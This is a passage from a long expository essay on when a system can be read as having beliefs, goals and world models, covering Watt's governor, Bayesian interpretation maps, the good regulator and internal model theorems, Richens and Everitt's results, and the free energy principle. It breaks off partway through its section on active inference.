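The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished two ways of predicting what a system will do. In the physical stance, we use the laws that govern its parts. In the intentional stance, we ignore the parts and work out what a rational agent with certain beliefs and desires would do. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, summarise his proposal as saying that we should treat a system as an agent if the intentional stance improves our predictions beyond what the physical stance gives us. This test doesn't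 tell us whether any particular part of the system is a belief, a question cognitive scientists have debated using the example of a steam engine.

### Watt's governor

James Watt wanted his engine's flywheel to turn at a constant speed. He linked it to a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball on the end. When the flywheel speeds up, the arms rise and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the flywheel slows down, the arms fall and the valve opens.

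In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued that the governor controls the engine without representing anything. He concluded, in Tonneau's summary, that cognition is more like this kind of dynamical system than like a digital computer. For contrast, he described a computational governor that repeatedly measures the speed, compares it with the target, calculates a change to the valve and makes it. Van Gelder accepts that a representation is a state that stands in for something else and so lets the system behave appropriately, but he denies that the angle of the arms stands in for the engine's speed. Bechtel's *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* starts from much the same definition and concludes that the angle does stand in for the speed.

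Part of the dispute is about delay. In 1868 James Clerk Maxwell described the arms by an equation that we can write as

$$\frac{d^2\varphi}{dt^2}=s^2\cos\varphi\,\sin\varphi-\frac{g}{l}\sin\varphi-r\frac{d\varphi}{dt},$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, $s$ the spindle's speed, $l$ the length of the arms, $g$ gravity and $r$ friction. At a steady speed the arms settle where $\cos\varphi=g/(ls^2)$. Arms half a metre long settle at 45° when the spindle makes 50 turns a minute, and at 60° when it makes 60. But if the spindle jumps from 50 turns to 60, the arms are still near 45° for a moment, and the valve is already responding to them. Van Gelder concludes that the angle doesn't even correlate with the speed except at equilibrium. Bechtel replies that a representation can be late or wrong. He cites the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who argues that the alarms of a radiation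 detector would represent leaks even if every one of them was false, because detecting leaks is the detector's function.

Van Gelder and Bechtel agree that correlation alone would not make the angle of the governor's arms a representation of the engine's speed. Bechtel also requires a user that employs the state because of the information it carries. In the engine, that user is the valve. A flywheel's speed can't move a valve directly, so Watt added the arms to turn speed into an angle that can. Van Gelder objects that engineers explain the governor without mentioning representations. Bechtel answers that their explanations still rely on the angle standing in for the speed.

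Van Gelder's deepest objection is that the governor's arm angle and the engine's speed continuously determine each other, a relationship he considers too subtle for the concept of representation to capture. Bechtel doesn't see why something can't stand in for a thing it is helping to change.

The two philosophers agree about how every part of the engine moves, so further measurement wouldn't settle their disagreement. I think Bechtel is right that delay doesn't rule out representation, but his criterion is too loose to determine what speed an angle of 52° represents while the engine is accelerating, or how much confidence in that speed it represents.

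### Beliefs that follow Bayes's rule

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, give a more exact test. They consider any machine that has internal states and receives inputs. An input $x$ moves the machine from its current state $m$ to a new state $m'$, perhaps at random. To interpret the machine, we first choose a model of the world with hidden states $z$. The model gives $\kappa(z',x\mid z)$, the probability that the world moves from $z$ to $z'$ and produces the input $x$. We then choose an interpretation map $\psi$, which assigns a belief $\psi(z\mid m)$ to each internal state $m$. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever $x$ can take the machine from $m$ to $m'$,

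$$\psi(z'\mid m')=\frac{\sum_z \kappa(z',x\mid z)\,\psi(z\mid m)}{\sum_{z,z''}\kappa(z'',x\mid z)\,\psi(z\mid m)}.$$

The left side is the belief the map assigns to the new state. The right side is the old belief updated on the input $x$ by Bayes's rule. If the old belief gave $x$ probability zero, the denominator is zero and any new belief is acceptable.

One of their examples is a machine that stores the number of heads minus the number of tails in a series of coin tosses. Suppose someone is tossing one of two coins. Coin A lands heads with probability $b$, which is above 1/2, and coin B lands heads with probability $1-b$. If a count of zero means that both coins are equally likely, then a count of $k$ means that

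$$\psi(A\mid k)=\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-b}{b}\right)^{k}}.$$

The interpretation is consistent because the odds change as Bayes's rule requires. The odds on coin A are $(b/(1-b))^k$. A head raises $k$ by one and so multiplies the odds by $b/(1-b)$, while a tail lowers $k$ by one and so divides them by the same factor.

If the coins have biases of 0.6 and 0.4, a count of three net heads corresponds to a probability of 0.771 that the coin is A. With biases of 0.8 and 0.2, the same count corresponds to 0.985. Virgo and colleagues use 0.75 and 0.25, which give 0.964. The counter works identically in all three cases, so we can't determine which probability it represents by examining it.

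This interpretation doesn't work for every pair of coins. Suppose coin A lands heads with probability 0.9 and coin B is fair. A head then multiplies the odds on A by 1.8, and a tail multiplies them by 0.2. After one of each, the odds are 0.36 times what they were, but the counter has returned to its old value. An interpretation map must assign a single belief to each count, so the interpretation fails. For a head and a tail to cancel, the two coins' probabilities of heads must add up to 1 (or be equal, in which case the tosses give no evidence about which coin it is).

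A machine that stores separate counts of heads and tails has more interpretations. We can treat the counts as a belief about the bias of a single unknown coin. If every bias is equally likely at first, the probability of another head is 0.8 after 3 heads and no tails, and 0.56 after 13 heads and 10 tails. We can also subtract one count from the other and use the two-coin interpretation. Both interpretations are consistent, although the two-coin interpretation assigns the same belief in both cases because the difference is 3 in each.

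The beliefs also needn't be true. Consistency depends only on the machine's own dynamics and the chosen model, so the real source of the inputs is irrelevant. If someone feeds the counter heads and tails in strict alternation, the count goes back and forth between 0 and 1. In the two-coin interpretation, the machine keeps drawing weak conclusions about coins that don't exist and never notices the pattern. (By contrast, work on the free energy principle usually derives the model from the system's actual surroundings.)

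A similar analysis applies to the delay in Watt's governor. Suppose, as a simplification, that the speed the arms indicate, $\hat s$, approaches the spindle's speed $s$ according to

$$\frac{d\hat s}{dt}=L(s-\hat s).$$

This has the same form as the pole's estimator, without the terms for the pole's own motion. If $L=\sqrt{Q/R}$, it is the optimal estimate of an underlying speed that drifts at random with intensity $Q$, where the spindle's speed is a measurement of that underlying speed with noise of intensity $R$. On this interpretation, the arms should lag, because a sudden change in the spindle's speed may just be noise. The belief is a bell curve centred on $\hat s$ with variance $\sqrt{QR}$. Quadrupling both intensities quadruples the variance but leaves $L$ unchanged. So even if the arms represent a speed, we can't infer from their motion how confident the belief is.

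### Trivial interpretations

Every machine has a trivial interpretation that assigns the same belief to all its states, since we can always model the inputs as uninformative. This is the only kind of interpretation available if the machine has finitely many states and, whatever the input, some chance of jumping from any state to any other. After a given input, Bayes's rule allows only one new belief, but the machine might now be in any of its states, so they must all have that belief.

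Virgo and colleagues note that the test depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how probable they are. A memory with a one-in-a-billion chance of jumping to any other state therefore fails as completely as one that jumps at random every time. This makes the test too strict for most real hardware and for all living things. Virgo and colleagues expect a similar condition to exist for approximate Bayesian updating, but they don't supply one.

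Limited memory can have the same effect. Suppose the coin counter stops at 999. At 999, another head doesn't change the count, so it can't change the belief either. With biases of 0.6 and 0.4, a head leaves the belief unchanged only if the belief is already certain. But then one tail can't reduce the certainty, so 998 must be just as certain, and so on down to the lowest count. Only the unlimited counter is a consistent reasoner about these two coins, although the limited one would do nearly as well in practice.

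For deterministic machines, the test is too lenient in another way. We can imagine that the world contains a hidden copy of the machine that receives the same inputs, and interpret each internal state as certainty that the copy is in the same state. Any input moves both to the same new state, so this interpretation is always consistent. It isn't trivial in the earlier sense, because different states have different beliefs, but we learn nothing from it. Shah's utility function, which rewards an agent for whatever it was going to do, is uninformative about goals in the same way.

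This kind of interpretation is sometimes sensible, as a thermostat shows. Its one bit of memory is a poor belief about whether the room is too cold, since the bit can be on or off at 65°F. But the bit can be read consistently as a belief about which limit of its band the temperature last passed, because nothing else changes it. This belief restates the bit's switching rule, but it is also about the room.

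### Adding goals

A machine that only updates beliefs does not act on them. Biehl and Virgo therefore give it outputs and interpret these as actions in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), with a reward $r(z,a)$ for taking action $a$ in hidden state $z$. The model $\kappa$ now also depends on the action. This covers van Gelder's case of two things that determine each other, because the belief update takes into account the effect of the machine's latest action on the world.

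An interpretation must now pass two tests. The beliefs have to follow Bayes's rule as before, and the output $\omega(m)$ in every internal state has to be optimal for the belief assigned to that state:

$$\omega(m)=\underset{a}{\arg\max}\left[\sum_z\psi(z\mid m)\,r(z,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[V(\text{next belief})\bigr]\right].$$

Here $V$ is the value function, which now depends on the belief, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The rewards exist only in the interpretation, and the machine never receives them.

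Biehl and Virgo prove that such machines exist by constructing one from a problem that Edward Sondik solved in 1978. The machine stores one number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability of one of two hidden states. It takes one action if the number is below 0.1188 and another if it is above. If the number is 0.5, one of the machine's two possible inputs moves it to 0.648 and the other to 0.12, as Bayes's rule requires in Sondik's problem.

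The coin counter becomes such a machine if it bets on coin A when the count is positive, on coin B when it is negative, and on either coin at zero, with a reward of 1 for each correct bet. This policy is optimal both with biases of 0.6 and 0.4 and with biases of 0.8 and 0.2, because the same coin is more likely in both cases. A perverse interpretation that swaps the two coins in the model and rewards wrong bets is also valid. Under this interpretation, at a count of three the machine believes that coin A has a probability of 0.229 and bets on it to lose.

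We can narrow down the machine's beliefs by letting it decline to bet. Suppose a wrong bet loses 9, so that betting is worthwhile only if the odds on the favoured coin are at least 9 to 1. The machine should then bet once the count is 2 away from zero if the biases are 0.8 and 0.2, but wait until the count is 6 away if they are 0.6 and 0.4. So if we know the stakes, a machine that starts betting at 2 can't have biases of 0.6 and 0.4 in its model.

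But the stakes are also part of the interpretation. If a wrong bet loses only 2, a machine with biases of 0.6 and 0.4 should also start betting at a count of 2, where the odds are 2.25 to 1, and decline at a count of 1, where they are 1.5 to 1. So we could interpret the same machine as having stronger beliefs and more to lose from a wrong bet, or weaker beliefs and less to lose.

Biehl and Virgo check an interpretation against the machine's internal dynamics, whereas Dennett asks whether it helps to predict behaviour. Biehl and Virgo admit that knowing these dynamics is a strong assumption. Their method also allows a machine with no outputs to be interpreted as acting on the world. Its actions then exist only in the interpretation, as the rewards do.

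### What behaviour alone allows

McGregor and colleagues ignore a system's internal states and consider only its policy. They replace rewards with an event called success, and the agent's goal is to maximise the probability that success happens at least once. They call a model of the world combined with this goal a teleo-environment. A teleo-environment is a permissible description of a system's beliefs and goal if the system's policy is optimal for it.

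The main result proved in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) is that every deterministic policy is the only optimal policy for some teleo-environment. One can always construct an environment in which the first departure from the policy makes success impossible. A random policy can't be the only optimal one, because it is a mixture of deterministic policies that must all be optimal if it is. The paper presents the result as a challenge to any method that tries to tell agents from other systems by their behaviour.

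The result loosely resembles the representation theorems of decision theory, but it assumes much less. Those theorems, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, take an agent's preferences as given. McGregor and colleagues assume only that we know what the system does, which doesn't reveal its preferences unless we also know its beliefs. Their interpretations are therefore less unique. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem determines a utility function up to the choice of a zero point and a unit, but a single policy may be uniquely optimal for teleo-environments that differ in much more than that.

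They also ask how the attributed beliefs should change over time, and the answer isn't quite Bayes's rule. Suppose an agent needs to succeed at least once. Its first step either succeeds, with probability 0.9, and leads to room X, or fails and leads to room Y. The rooms look the same, so Bayes's rule gives a probability of 0.9 that the agent is in X. In X, only action A would bring a second success, and in Y, only action B would bring a first. The agent should still choose B, because its choice matters only if it is in Y. Choosing B guarantees at least one success, while choosing A leaves the probability at 0.9.

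An observer who looks only at the second step might infer that the agent believes it is in Y, although the evidence favours X by nine to one. This belief comes from conditioning on the agent not having succeeded yet, even though it probably has. McGregor and colleagues call this value-laden filtering, and prove that we can always attribute beliefs that update this way to an agent with an optimal policy. We can also keep the ordinary Bayesian belief, a 0.9 chance of being in X, if we change the goal so that a second success doesn't count. Both descriptions fit the same behaviour, so whether the agent's belief looks distorted depends on how we describe its goal.

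Limits on memory can break even this weaker consistency. McGregor and colleagues show this with a version of the absent-minded driver puzzle. In a simple form, the driver has to leave the motorway at the second exit but can't remember whether he has passed the first. If he drives on with probability $p$ at each exit, he succeeds with probability $p(1-p)$, which is highest at $p=1/2$. So the only optimal policy without memory is to toss a fair coin at each exit. Once he has passed the first exit, however, the best policy is to leave at the next one for certain. He still tosses a coin there, so his policy is not optimal for the updated problem.

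McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out an important part of Dennett's idea, that the intentional stance is much more useful for some systems than for others. They can say which beliefs and goals are permissible for a system but not which are better. Nor can they distinguish between beliefs that have the same content in different forms. An ideal agent would behave identically whether it believed that a jar holds seven biscuits or that the square of the number of biscuits is 49, but people take longer over one than the other and make different mistakes with each.

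A machine's origin might help us choose between interpretations. Virgo and colleagues suggest in a footnote that a designer's intention might favour one interpretation, or that evolution might have selected for one. This is close to Bechtel's argument that the governor's arms represent speed because Watt put them there for the valve to use. If an engineer built the coin counter for biases of 0.6 and 0.4, we have a reason from outside the counter to say that three net heads mean 0.771.

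## Does reaching goals under many disturbances require a model of the world?

The rule $u=-3x$ brings the pole upright from every starting lean, although it uses only the current reading. It would also work on any other pole whose lean changes at the rate $ax+u$ with $a$ below 3, because the rule turns that rate into $(a-3)x$. Someone who knows only that the rule works can't tell which of these poles the engineer designed it for.

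Now suppose we also know that the rule is optimal for the cost $3x^2+u^2$. The optimal gain for this cost is $a+\sqrt{a^2+3}$, which equals 3 only if $a=1$, so we can work out the pole's dynamics from the rule. A system may need very little information about the world to have a wide basin of attraction, but it can need a lot to achieve the best possible performance on a known goal. Researchers have tried to make this exact in several theorems.

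### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*, claimed that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning roughly that the two have the same structure. They concluded that the brain, so far as it regulates well and efficiently, must learn by forming models of its environment.

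The theorem itself shows only that the simplest of the best regulators always gives the same response to the same disturbance. The disturbance and the regulator's response together fix the outcome, and the regulator succeeds to the extent that it keeps the entropy of the outcome low, which means making the outcome predictable. Suppose it sometimes gives one response to a disturbance and sometimes another, and the two lead to different outcomes. It could make outcomes more predictable by always choosing the response whose outcome is already more common. So the best regulator produces only one outcome for each disturbance. Several responses may lead to that outcome, and the simplest of the best regulators uses just one of them.

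Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that the good regulator theorem shows only that the regulator has a deterministic policy, which readers then interpret as a model. The policy can even be constant. If closing the shutters keeps the air in a room still whichever way the wind blows, the best regulator always closes them, and its "model" is the same for every wind direction. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, cite John Wentworth's essay *Fixing the good regulator theorem* (2021) for the point that the policy can be trivial. Low entropy is also an odd measure of success, since a regulator that reliably kept the room at 100°F would get a perfect score.

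We can get a stronger result by making the regulator store its observations before it learns its goal. Suppose that, like the coin counter, it can bet on which of two coins with biases of 0.6 and 0.4 someone is tossing, but it learns the stakes only after the tosses. If a correct bet wins 1 and a wrong one loses 3, it should bet after three net heads but decline after two. A regulator whose memory doesn't distinguish the two counts will do worse at these stakes than one whose memory does.

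For any two different odds, the best choice differs at some stakes. A regulator that does as well as possible whatever the stakes must therefore have a different memory state for each set of odds. If the stakes were fixed in advance as even, it would need to store only which coin was more likely. The regulator needs a detailed memory because its goal can vary.

### The internal model principle

Control theory has a related result, the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham developed for linear systems in the 1970s. Suppose a room's temperature differs from its target by $x$, and

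$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-x+u+d,$$

where $u$ is the controller's correction and $d=1$ is a constant disturbance, such as heat from an oven. Proportional control makes the correction a multiple of the error. With $u=-9x$, the equation becomes $dx/dt=-10x+1$, and the error settles at 0.1. A gain of 99 would reduce it to 0.01, but no finite gain removes it, because without an error there would be no correction.

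An integral term does remove it. Let $u=-9x-w$, where $w$ accumulates past errors according to $dw/dt=16x$. Since $w$ changes whenever $x$ is not zero, the system can come to rest only at $x=0$ and $w=1$. If $d$ rises to 3, $w$ also rises to 3.

A controller that removes the error needs something like $w$. To keep $x$ at zero, the correction must equal $-d$ at every moment. But the controller reads only $x$, which stays at zero whatever $d$ is, so it has to generate $-d$ from its own internal state. An integrator with no input holds its value, just as a constant disturbance does. If the disturbance grows steadily, with $d=t$, the same controller leaves an error of 1/16, and removing it takes a second integrator. To cancel an oscillating disturbance, the controller needs an internal oscillator of the same frequency.

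The argument depends on what the controller can measure and how exact it has to be. If the controller could measure the oven's heat directly, it could set $u=-d$ and would need no memory. This fits the roboticist Rodney Brooks's view, discussed by Richens and colleagues, that the world is its own best model. If an error of 0.1 is acceptable, proportional control is enough.

Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, set out the assumptions behind an abstract version of the principle. An environment runs by itself and disturbs a plant (here, the room), and the controller observes only the plant. From any starting point, the whole system must eventually enter a set of target states and stay there. After that, the controller's next state must depend only on its own current state. It follows that there is a map $\mu$ from states of the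 whole system to states of the controller such that

$$\mu(\text{next}(s))=\text{next}(\mu(s)).$$

Letting the whole system take a step and then applying the map gives the same result as applying the map and then letting the controller take a step. Baltieri and colleagues call such a map a model. To show that the controller models the environment in particular, we must also assume that in the long run each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the whole system. The integral controller satisfies this assumption because, once it has settled, $d=1$ occurs only with $x=0$ and $w=1$.

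Baltieri and colleagues consider this last assumption hard to motivate. They also call the assumption about the controller's next state quite strong, because a controller that has to keep a noisy system within a margin must go on reacting to it. The house thermostat doesn't satisfy that assumption either, since the temperature determines when the furnace switches off. The definition of a model also still admits a trivial case, where the controller has only one state and $\mu$ can send every state of the world to it.

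We get the Bayesian reading by reversing the map. Each controller state then corresponds to the set of world states that $\mu$ sends to it, which we can interpret as a belief, without probabilities, about which states are possible. Baltieri and colleagues prove that the resulting interpretation map is consistent. But these beliefs are very simple, because they never overlap and observations don't affect how they change. The coin counter differs in both respects, because every count leaves both coins possible and every toss changes its belief.

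The theorem also applies only after the integral controller has settled. It doesn't cover the period when $w$ is still climbing towards 1, when the controller is responding to its readings and seems most like a learner. Baltieri and colleagues emphasise that the map exists in a designer's or theorist's description of the system, not in the controller itself.

### Recovering a causal model from choices

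Richens and Everitt consider agents that still do well when someone changes how the world works. In their setting, an agent observes some variables and makes one decision. Its utility depends on the decision and on the environment, but the decision doesn't affect the environment. Someone else can make local interventions, which replace a variable's value with a function of that value, for example by fixing or flipping it. That person can also choose between interventions at random, or hide some of the agent's observations. The agent knows which intervention, or which random mixture, is in force.

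Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent's policy is optimal under all of these changes, its choices almost always determine a causal model of everything that influences its utility. The model includes which variables affect which others and with what probabilities, even for variables the agent never observes. They assume that we know the agent's utility function and that no single decision is best in every circumstance.

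The proof looks for the point at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose a gardener chooses between boots and shoes before going outside. Compared with shoes, boots are better by 1 if the grass is wet and worse by 2 if it is dry. We want to know $p$, the probability that the grass gets wet when we turn on the sprinkler. We tell the gardener that we will turn it on with probability $q$, and otherwise dry the grass by hand. The grass is then wet with probability $pq$, so the expected advantage of boots is

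$$pq-2(1-pq)=3pq-2.$$

The gardener should switch from shoes to boots at $q=2/(3p)$. If we vary $q$ and see the switch at 0.74, then $p$ is 0.90.

We can do the same with the sprinkler forced off, this time wetting the grass by hand in the remaining cases. A switch at $q=0.42$ means the grass is wet 20% of the time without the sprinkler. Since 0.9 and 0.2 differ, we can infer from the gardener's choice of footwear alone that the sprinkler affects the grass.

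We can still estimate $p$ if the gardener's policy isn't optimal. Regret is the expected utility an agent loses by not following the best policy. If we know only that the gardener's regret is at most 0.1, the switch may come anywhere between 0.70 and 0.78, which puts $p$ between 0.86 and 0.95. Richens and Everitt prove that the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to regret when regret is small, although the method may miss weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

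These are demanding assumptions. The agent must do well even when someone intervenes on every variable in the environment, although Richens and Everitt expect that less general agents would still reveal part of a causal model. The theorem also assumes that the agent's actions don't change the state on which its success depends, which excludes most control problems, including the pole and the thermostat. Richens and Everitt think the result extends to such problems, since they make this assumption mainly to simplify the proofs.

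### The rewired thermostat

Levine gives an example of what can go wrong without such a model. A thermostat whose output is connected to an air conditioner keeps cooling a room that is already too cold, like the thermostat with the reversed furnace.

In the equation for the room, rewiring changes $u$ to $-u$. Proportional control with a gain of 9 then gives $dx/dt=8x+d$, so errors grow. Adding the integral term doesn't help. It gives the controller a model of the disturbance, since it can reproduce any constant disturbance exactly, but the controller still has no information about how its own output affects the room.

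One extra bit of memory might be enough for the thermostat to recover from rewiring. If it reversed its switch whenever calling for heat had made the room colder, it would recover after some minutes, and the bit would record which way it was wired. That bit would be a very small world model of the kind that rewiring requires.

Levine argues more generally that an agent would need a world model to track what each mechanism does if it were to keep succeeding through such rewirings, and presents Richens and Everitt's theorem as a precise version of this claim. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to the thermostat, because the thermostat's output changes the temperature.

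### Long chains of goals

Richens and colleagues drop this restriction, but keep the environment fixed and vary the goals instead. The environment has a finite number of states, which the agent observes fully, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Each goal it receives can be a chain of up to $n$ subgoals in a set order, or a choice between several such chains. The agent's failure rate is at most $\delta$, meaning its probability of success on each goal is at least $1-\delta$ times the highest possible.

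Let $P$ be the probability that a given action leads from one given state to another. The theorem says that the agent's policy determines an estimate $\hat P$ with

$$|\hat P-P|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The error therefore shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$. If $P=0.5$ and the agent always does as well as possible on chains of up to 101 subgoals, the error is at most 0.07. The same bound holds for an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, if it does so on chains of up to 1,001 subgoals. But if $P=0.001$, the bound for 101 subgoals is about 0.0045, more than four times $P$ itself, so even an optimal agent may have no useful estimate of such a rare event.

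The proof again uses the point at which the agent switches goals. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door with probability 0.7. We ask it to push the door ten times and let it choose between two goals: the door opens at most $r$ times, or it opens more than $r$ times. The goals are incompatible, so its actions show which one it is pursuing. The door opens more than 6 times with probability 0.65, and more than 7 times with probability 0.38. The best robot therefore chooses "more than $r$" when $r=6$ and "at most $r$" when $r=7$. From this switch we can infer that each push opens the door with probability between about 0.64 and 0.74.

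A robot that does only half as well as possible might choose the wrong goal at $r=6$ or $r=7$, but not at $r=5$ or $r=8$, where the wrong goal has a probability of only 0.15. With more pushes, the range in which it can choose wrongly becomes a smaller fraction of the total, which is why long chains provide so much information even about unreliable agents.

An agent whose goals must all come true immediately after its first action only needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, not how likely it is to succeed. Richens and colleagues prove that one can infer nothing about the transition probabilities from such an agent's policy, even if the policy is optimal.

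An experiment also tested the method on agents that break the theorem's assumptions. The environment had 20 states and 5 actions, and the agents learned from records of random behaviour. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The recovered probabilities still had a low average error, which fell roughly as $1/\sqrt n$ as the agents learned to handle longer chains.

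This theorem recovers less than the earlier one does. Suppose the sprinkler comes on and the grass gets wet within the same time step. The transition probabilities may be the same whether the sprinkler wets the grass or a sensor in the wet grass turns on the sprinkler. These probabilities are enough to plan for any goal, but not to predict what would happen if someone disabled the sensor. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

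In effect, their theorem assumes a very strong form of retargetability instead of a wide basin of attraction. We can also change a thermostat's goal by turning its dial, but burning gas whenever the sensor is colder than the setting works for every goal. So a thermostat can be retargetable and recover from many disturbances, yet we can learn almost nothing about the house from it.

### Recovering a model and having one inside

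Richens and colleagues say that general agents "contain" world models. They prove only that one can calculate a model from the agent's policy, and they acknowledge that this doesn't show that the agent uses the model, for instance to plan. Levine adds that Richens and Everitt's theorem leaves open whether the agent represents the model at all.

For example, the gardener might own a card that says to wear boots if the chance that the sprinkler is on is above 0.74. We can calculate from the card that the sprinkler wets the grass 90% of the time, but the gardener can follow it without thinking about wet grass. Whoever wrote the card may have known this, or the rule may have come from years of trial and error. So I think "must have learned" overstates what the theorems show about the agent itself.

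A card like this isn't practical for a general agent. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, there are up to $10^{100}$ different histories of 50 steps, and a complete table would need an entry for each combination of history and goal. Any physical agent must therefore generate its actions more compactly. A world model combined with a planner is an obvious way to do this, but the theorems don't limit the agent's size or speed, so they can't show that it is the only way.

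Alex Altair calls the open form of this question the agent structure problem, which asks whether a system that behaves like an agent must also have the internal structure of one. A positive answer would have to rule out enormous lookup tables and then show that the remaining systems have parts that work as beliefs and goals. None of the theorems above does this. For example, Richens and colleagues assume that the agent receives its goal as an input, so they can't show that the goal is a separate part of the agent.

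The recovered model may also differ from the one the agent uses. The theorem's algorithm recovers the true transition probabilities because the agent is assumed to succeed in the real environment. If we assume instead that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own model, the same algorithm recovers that model, even if it is false. An agent might also have an excellent model but plan so badly that we could recover little of the model from its behaviour.

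We can test whether an agent uses a model by changing the suspected model and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes to match. Richens and Everitt describe an experiment of this kind by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a language model to predict legal moves in Othello. Its internal activity contained a representation of the board. When the researchers altered this representation, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, even for positions unlike any in the training data. This is good evidence that the language model used the representation. But Richens and colleagues don't count a representation of the current state as a world model, because an agent that plans must also predict how its actions will change that state.

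## Does active inference unite the two models?

In active inference, a theory that began in neuroscience, researchers treat an agent's goals as predictions, like the contents of its world model. Levine gives the example of a creature that expects a body temperature of 37°C, finds the cold surprising and puts on a coat. This looks like a promising way to join the two models, because the state the body keeps returning to would also be the state the creature prefers.

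Active inference and the free energy principle are separate, though proponents usually present them together. The principle concerns any physical system that has a boundary and persists despite random disturbances. Its proponents conclude that the states inside the boundary behave as if they were inferring the states outside. Active inference is a rule for choosing actions, and an engineer can program a robot to follow it without accepting the principle.

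### Moving towards unsurprising states

Many theories in biology try to explain what things must do in order to exist. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, ask instead what things must do if they exist. They begin with a noisy dynamical system,

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=f(x)+\omega,$$

where $f(x)$ is the average rate at which the state changes and $\omega$ is random noise with covariance $2\Gamma$. If the thing lasts, then for as long as it lasts it has a steady-state density $p(x)$, a probability distribution over its states that doesn't change. The surprisal of a state is $S(x)=-\ln p(x)$, which is low for the states that the thing usually occupies. When the coefficients are constant, we can write the average motion as

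$$f(x)=Q\,\nabla S(x)-\Gamma\,\nabla S(x).$$

The first term moves the state around at constant surprisal, like a marble circling a bowl at one height, and the second moves it towards lower surprisal.

When the rule $u=-3x$ holds the pole up against random gusts, the pole's lean $x$ changes at an average rate of $-2x$, and the gusts spread the lean around upright with variance $\sigma^2/4$. The surprisal is therefore $2x^2/\sigma^2$ plus a constant, with slope $4x/\sigma^2$. Since $\Gamma=\sigma^2/2$, multiplying the slope by $-\Gamma$ gives $-2x$, the average rate at which the lean changes.

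In this sense the pole minimises its own surprisal, but so does a ball in a continually shaken bowl. We computed the surprisal from the behaviour, so the behaviour was bound to fit it, just as a system's dynamics fit Conley's complete Lyapunov function because the function is constructed from them.

Friston and colleagues accept this, calling the principle almost tautological and, as mathematics, unfalsifiable. They compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which doesn't explain how to throw a ball. A researcher has a falsifiable theory only after choosing a particular generative model, which describes how hidden states produce observations. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) takes the same position.

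### Reading beliefs into what lies inside a boundary

To get from surprisal to beliefs, proponents need a way to separate a thing from its surroundings. They use a Markov blanket, which is a set of boundary states. Once we know these states, learning the states inside gives us no further information about the states outside.

Proponents of active inference read beliefs into a system's internal states in roughly the following way. Suppose the wall of an unheated shed is a Markov blanket between the air inside and the air outdoors. When the wall is one degree warmer than usual, the outdoor air is on average two degrees warmer than usual and the air inside half a degree warmer. If we pair these averages, each extra degree inside stands for four extra degrees outdoors, and the shed behaves as if its air held an estimate of the outdoor temperature.

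This method ties beliefs to the system's real surroundings, which an interpretation map does not do. McGregor and colleagues note that researchers working on the free energy principle tend to look for one privileged belief for each system. But the method assigns beliefs even to a shed, although nothing in the shed uses them.

The wall may not be a Markov blanket, even if outdoor air affects the air inside only through the wall. Suppose the wall's temperature lags behind the outdoor temperature, and the temperature inside lags behind the wall's. If the wall is at 50°F and the air inside is at 55°F, the wall was probably warmer earlier and has been cooling, so the outdoor air is probably colder than we would guess from the wall alone. In the simplest linear model, where all three temperatures adjust at the same rate and only the outdoor air receives random shocks, each extra degree inside,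 for a given wall temperature, lowers the best estimate of the outdoor temperature by a degree and a third.

The difficulty arises because influence runs one way through the shed, which keeps the system out of equilibrium. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) examines the problem in two standard models of such systems. Living things are out of equilibrium too, so it matters how many systems meet the principle's conditions. Miguel Aguilera and colleagues took up that question in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021).

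*A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) had already challenged a derivation that Friston published in 2013. Friston, Da Costa and Parr replied in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020) that some of the criticisms were correct but none undermined the principle. Their reply focuses on how the circling part of the motion can couple a system's parts, and on the difference between exact and approximate Bayesian inference.

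In their 2022 paper, Friston and colleagues also define things by the probabilities of whole paths, which they find more straightforward than steady states. This does help with the shed, because if we know the wall's entire temperature history, we can learn nothing more about the weather from the air inside. But then the boundary's present state isn't enough to separate inside from outside.

Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues object in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* that a Markov blanket is a feature of a statistical model, and that showing it is a real boundary, such as a cell's membrane, takes a further argument. In the shed example, we made the wall a candidate blanket by choosing to track only three temperatures. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) responds that these two ways of understanding a blanket lie on a continuum.

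### Choosing actions by expected free energy

None of these disputes prevents us from using active inference to choose actions. It begins with perception. Given an observation $x$, an agent scores each possible belief $q$ about the hidden state by its variational free energy,

$$F(q,x)=\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x)\bigr)-\log p(x).$$

The first term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far $q$ is from the belief that Bayes's rule gives. It is zero if the two are equal and positive otherwise. The second term is the surprise of the observation, which doesn't depend on $q$.

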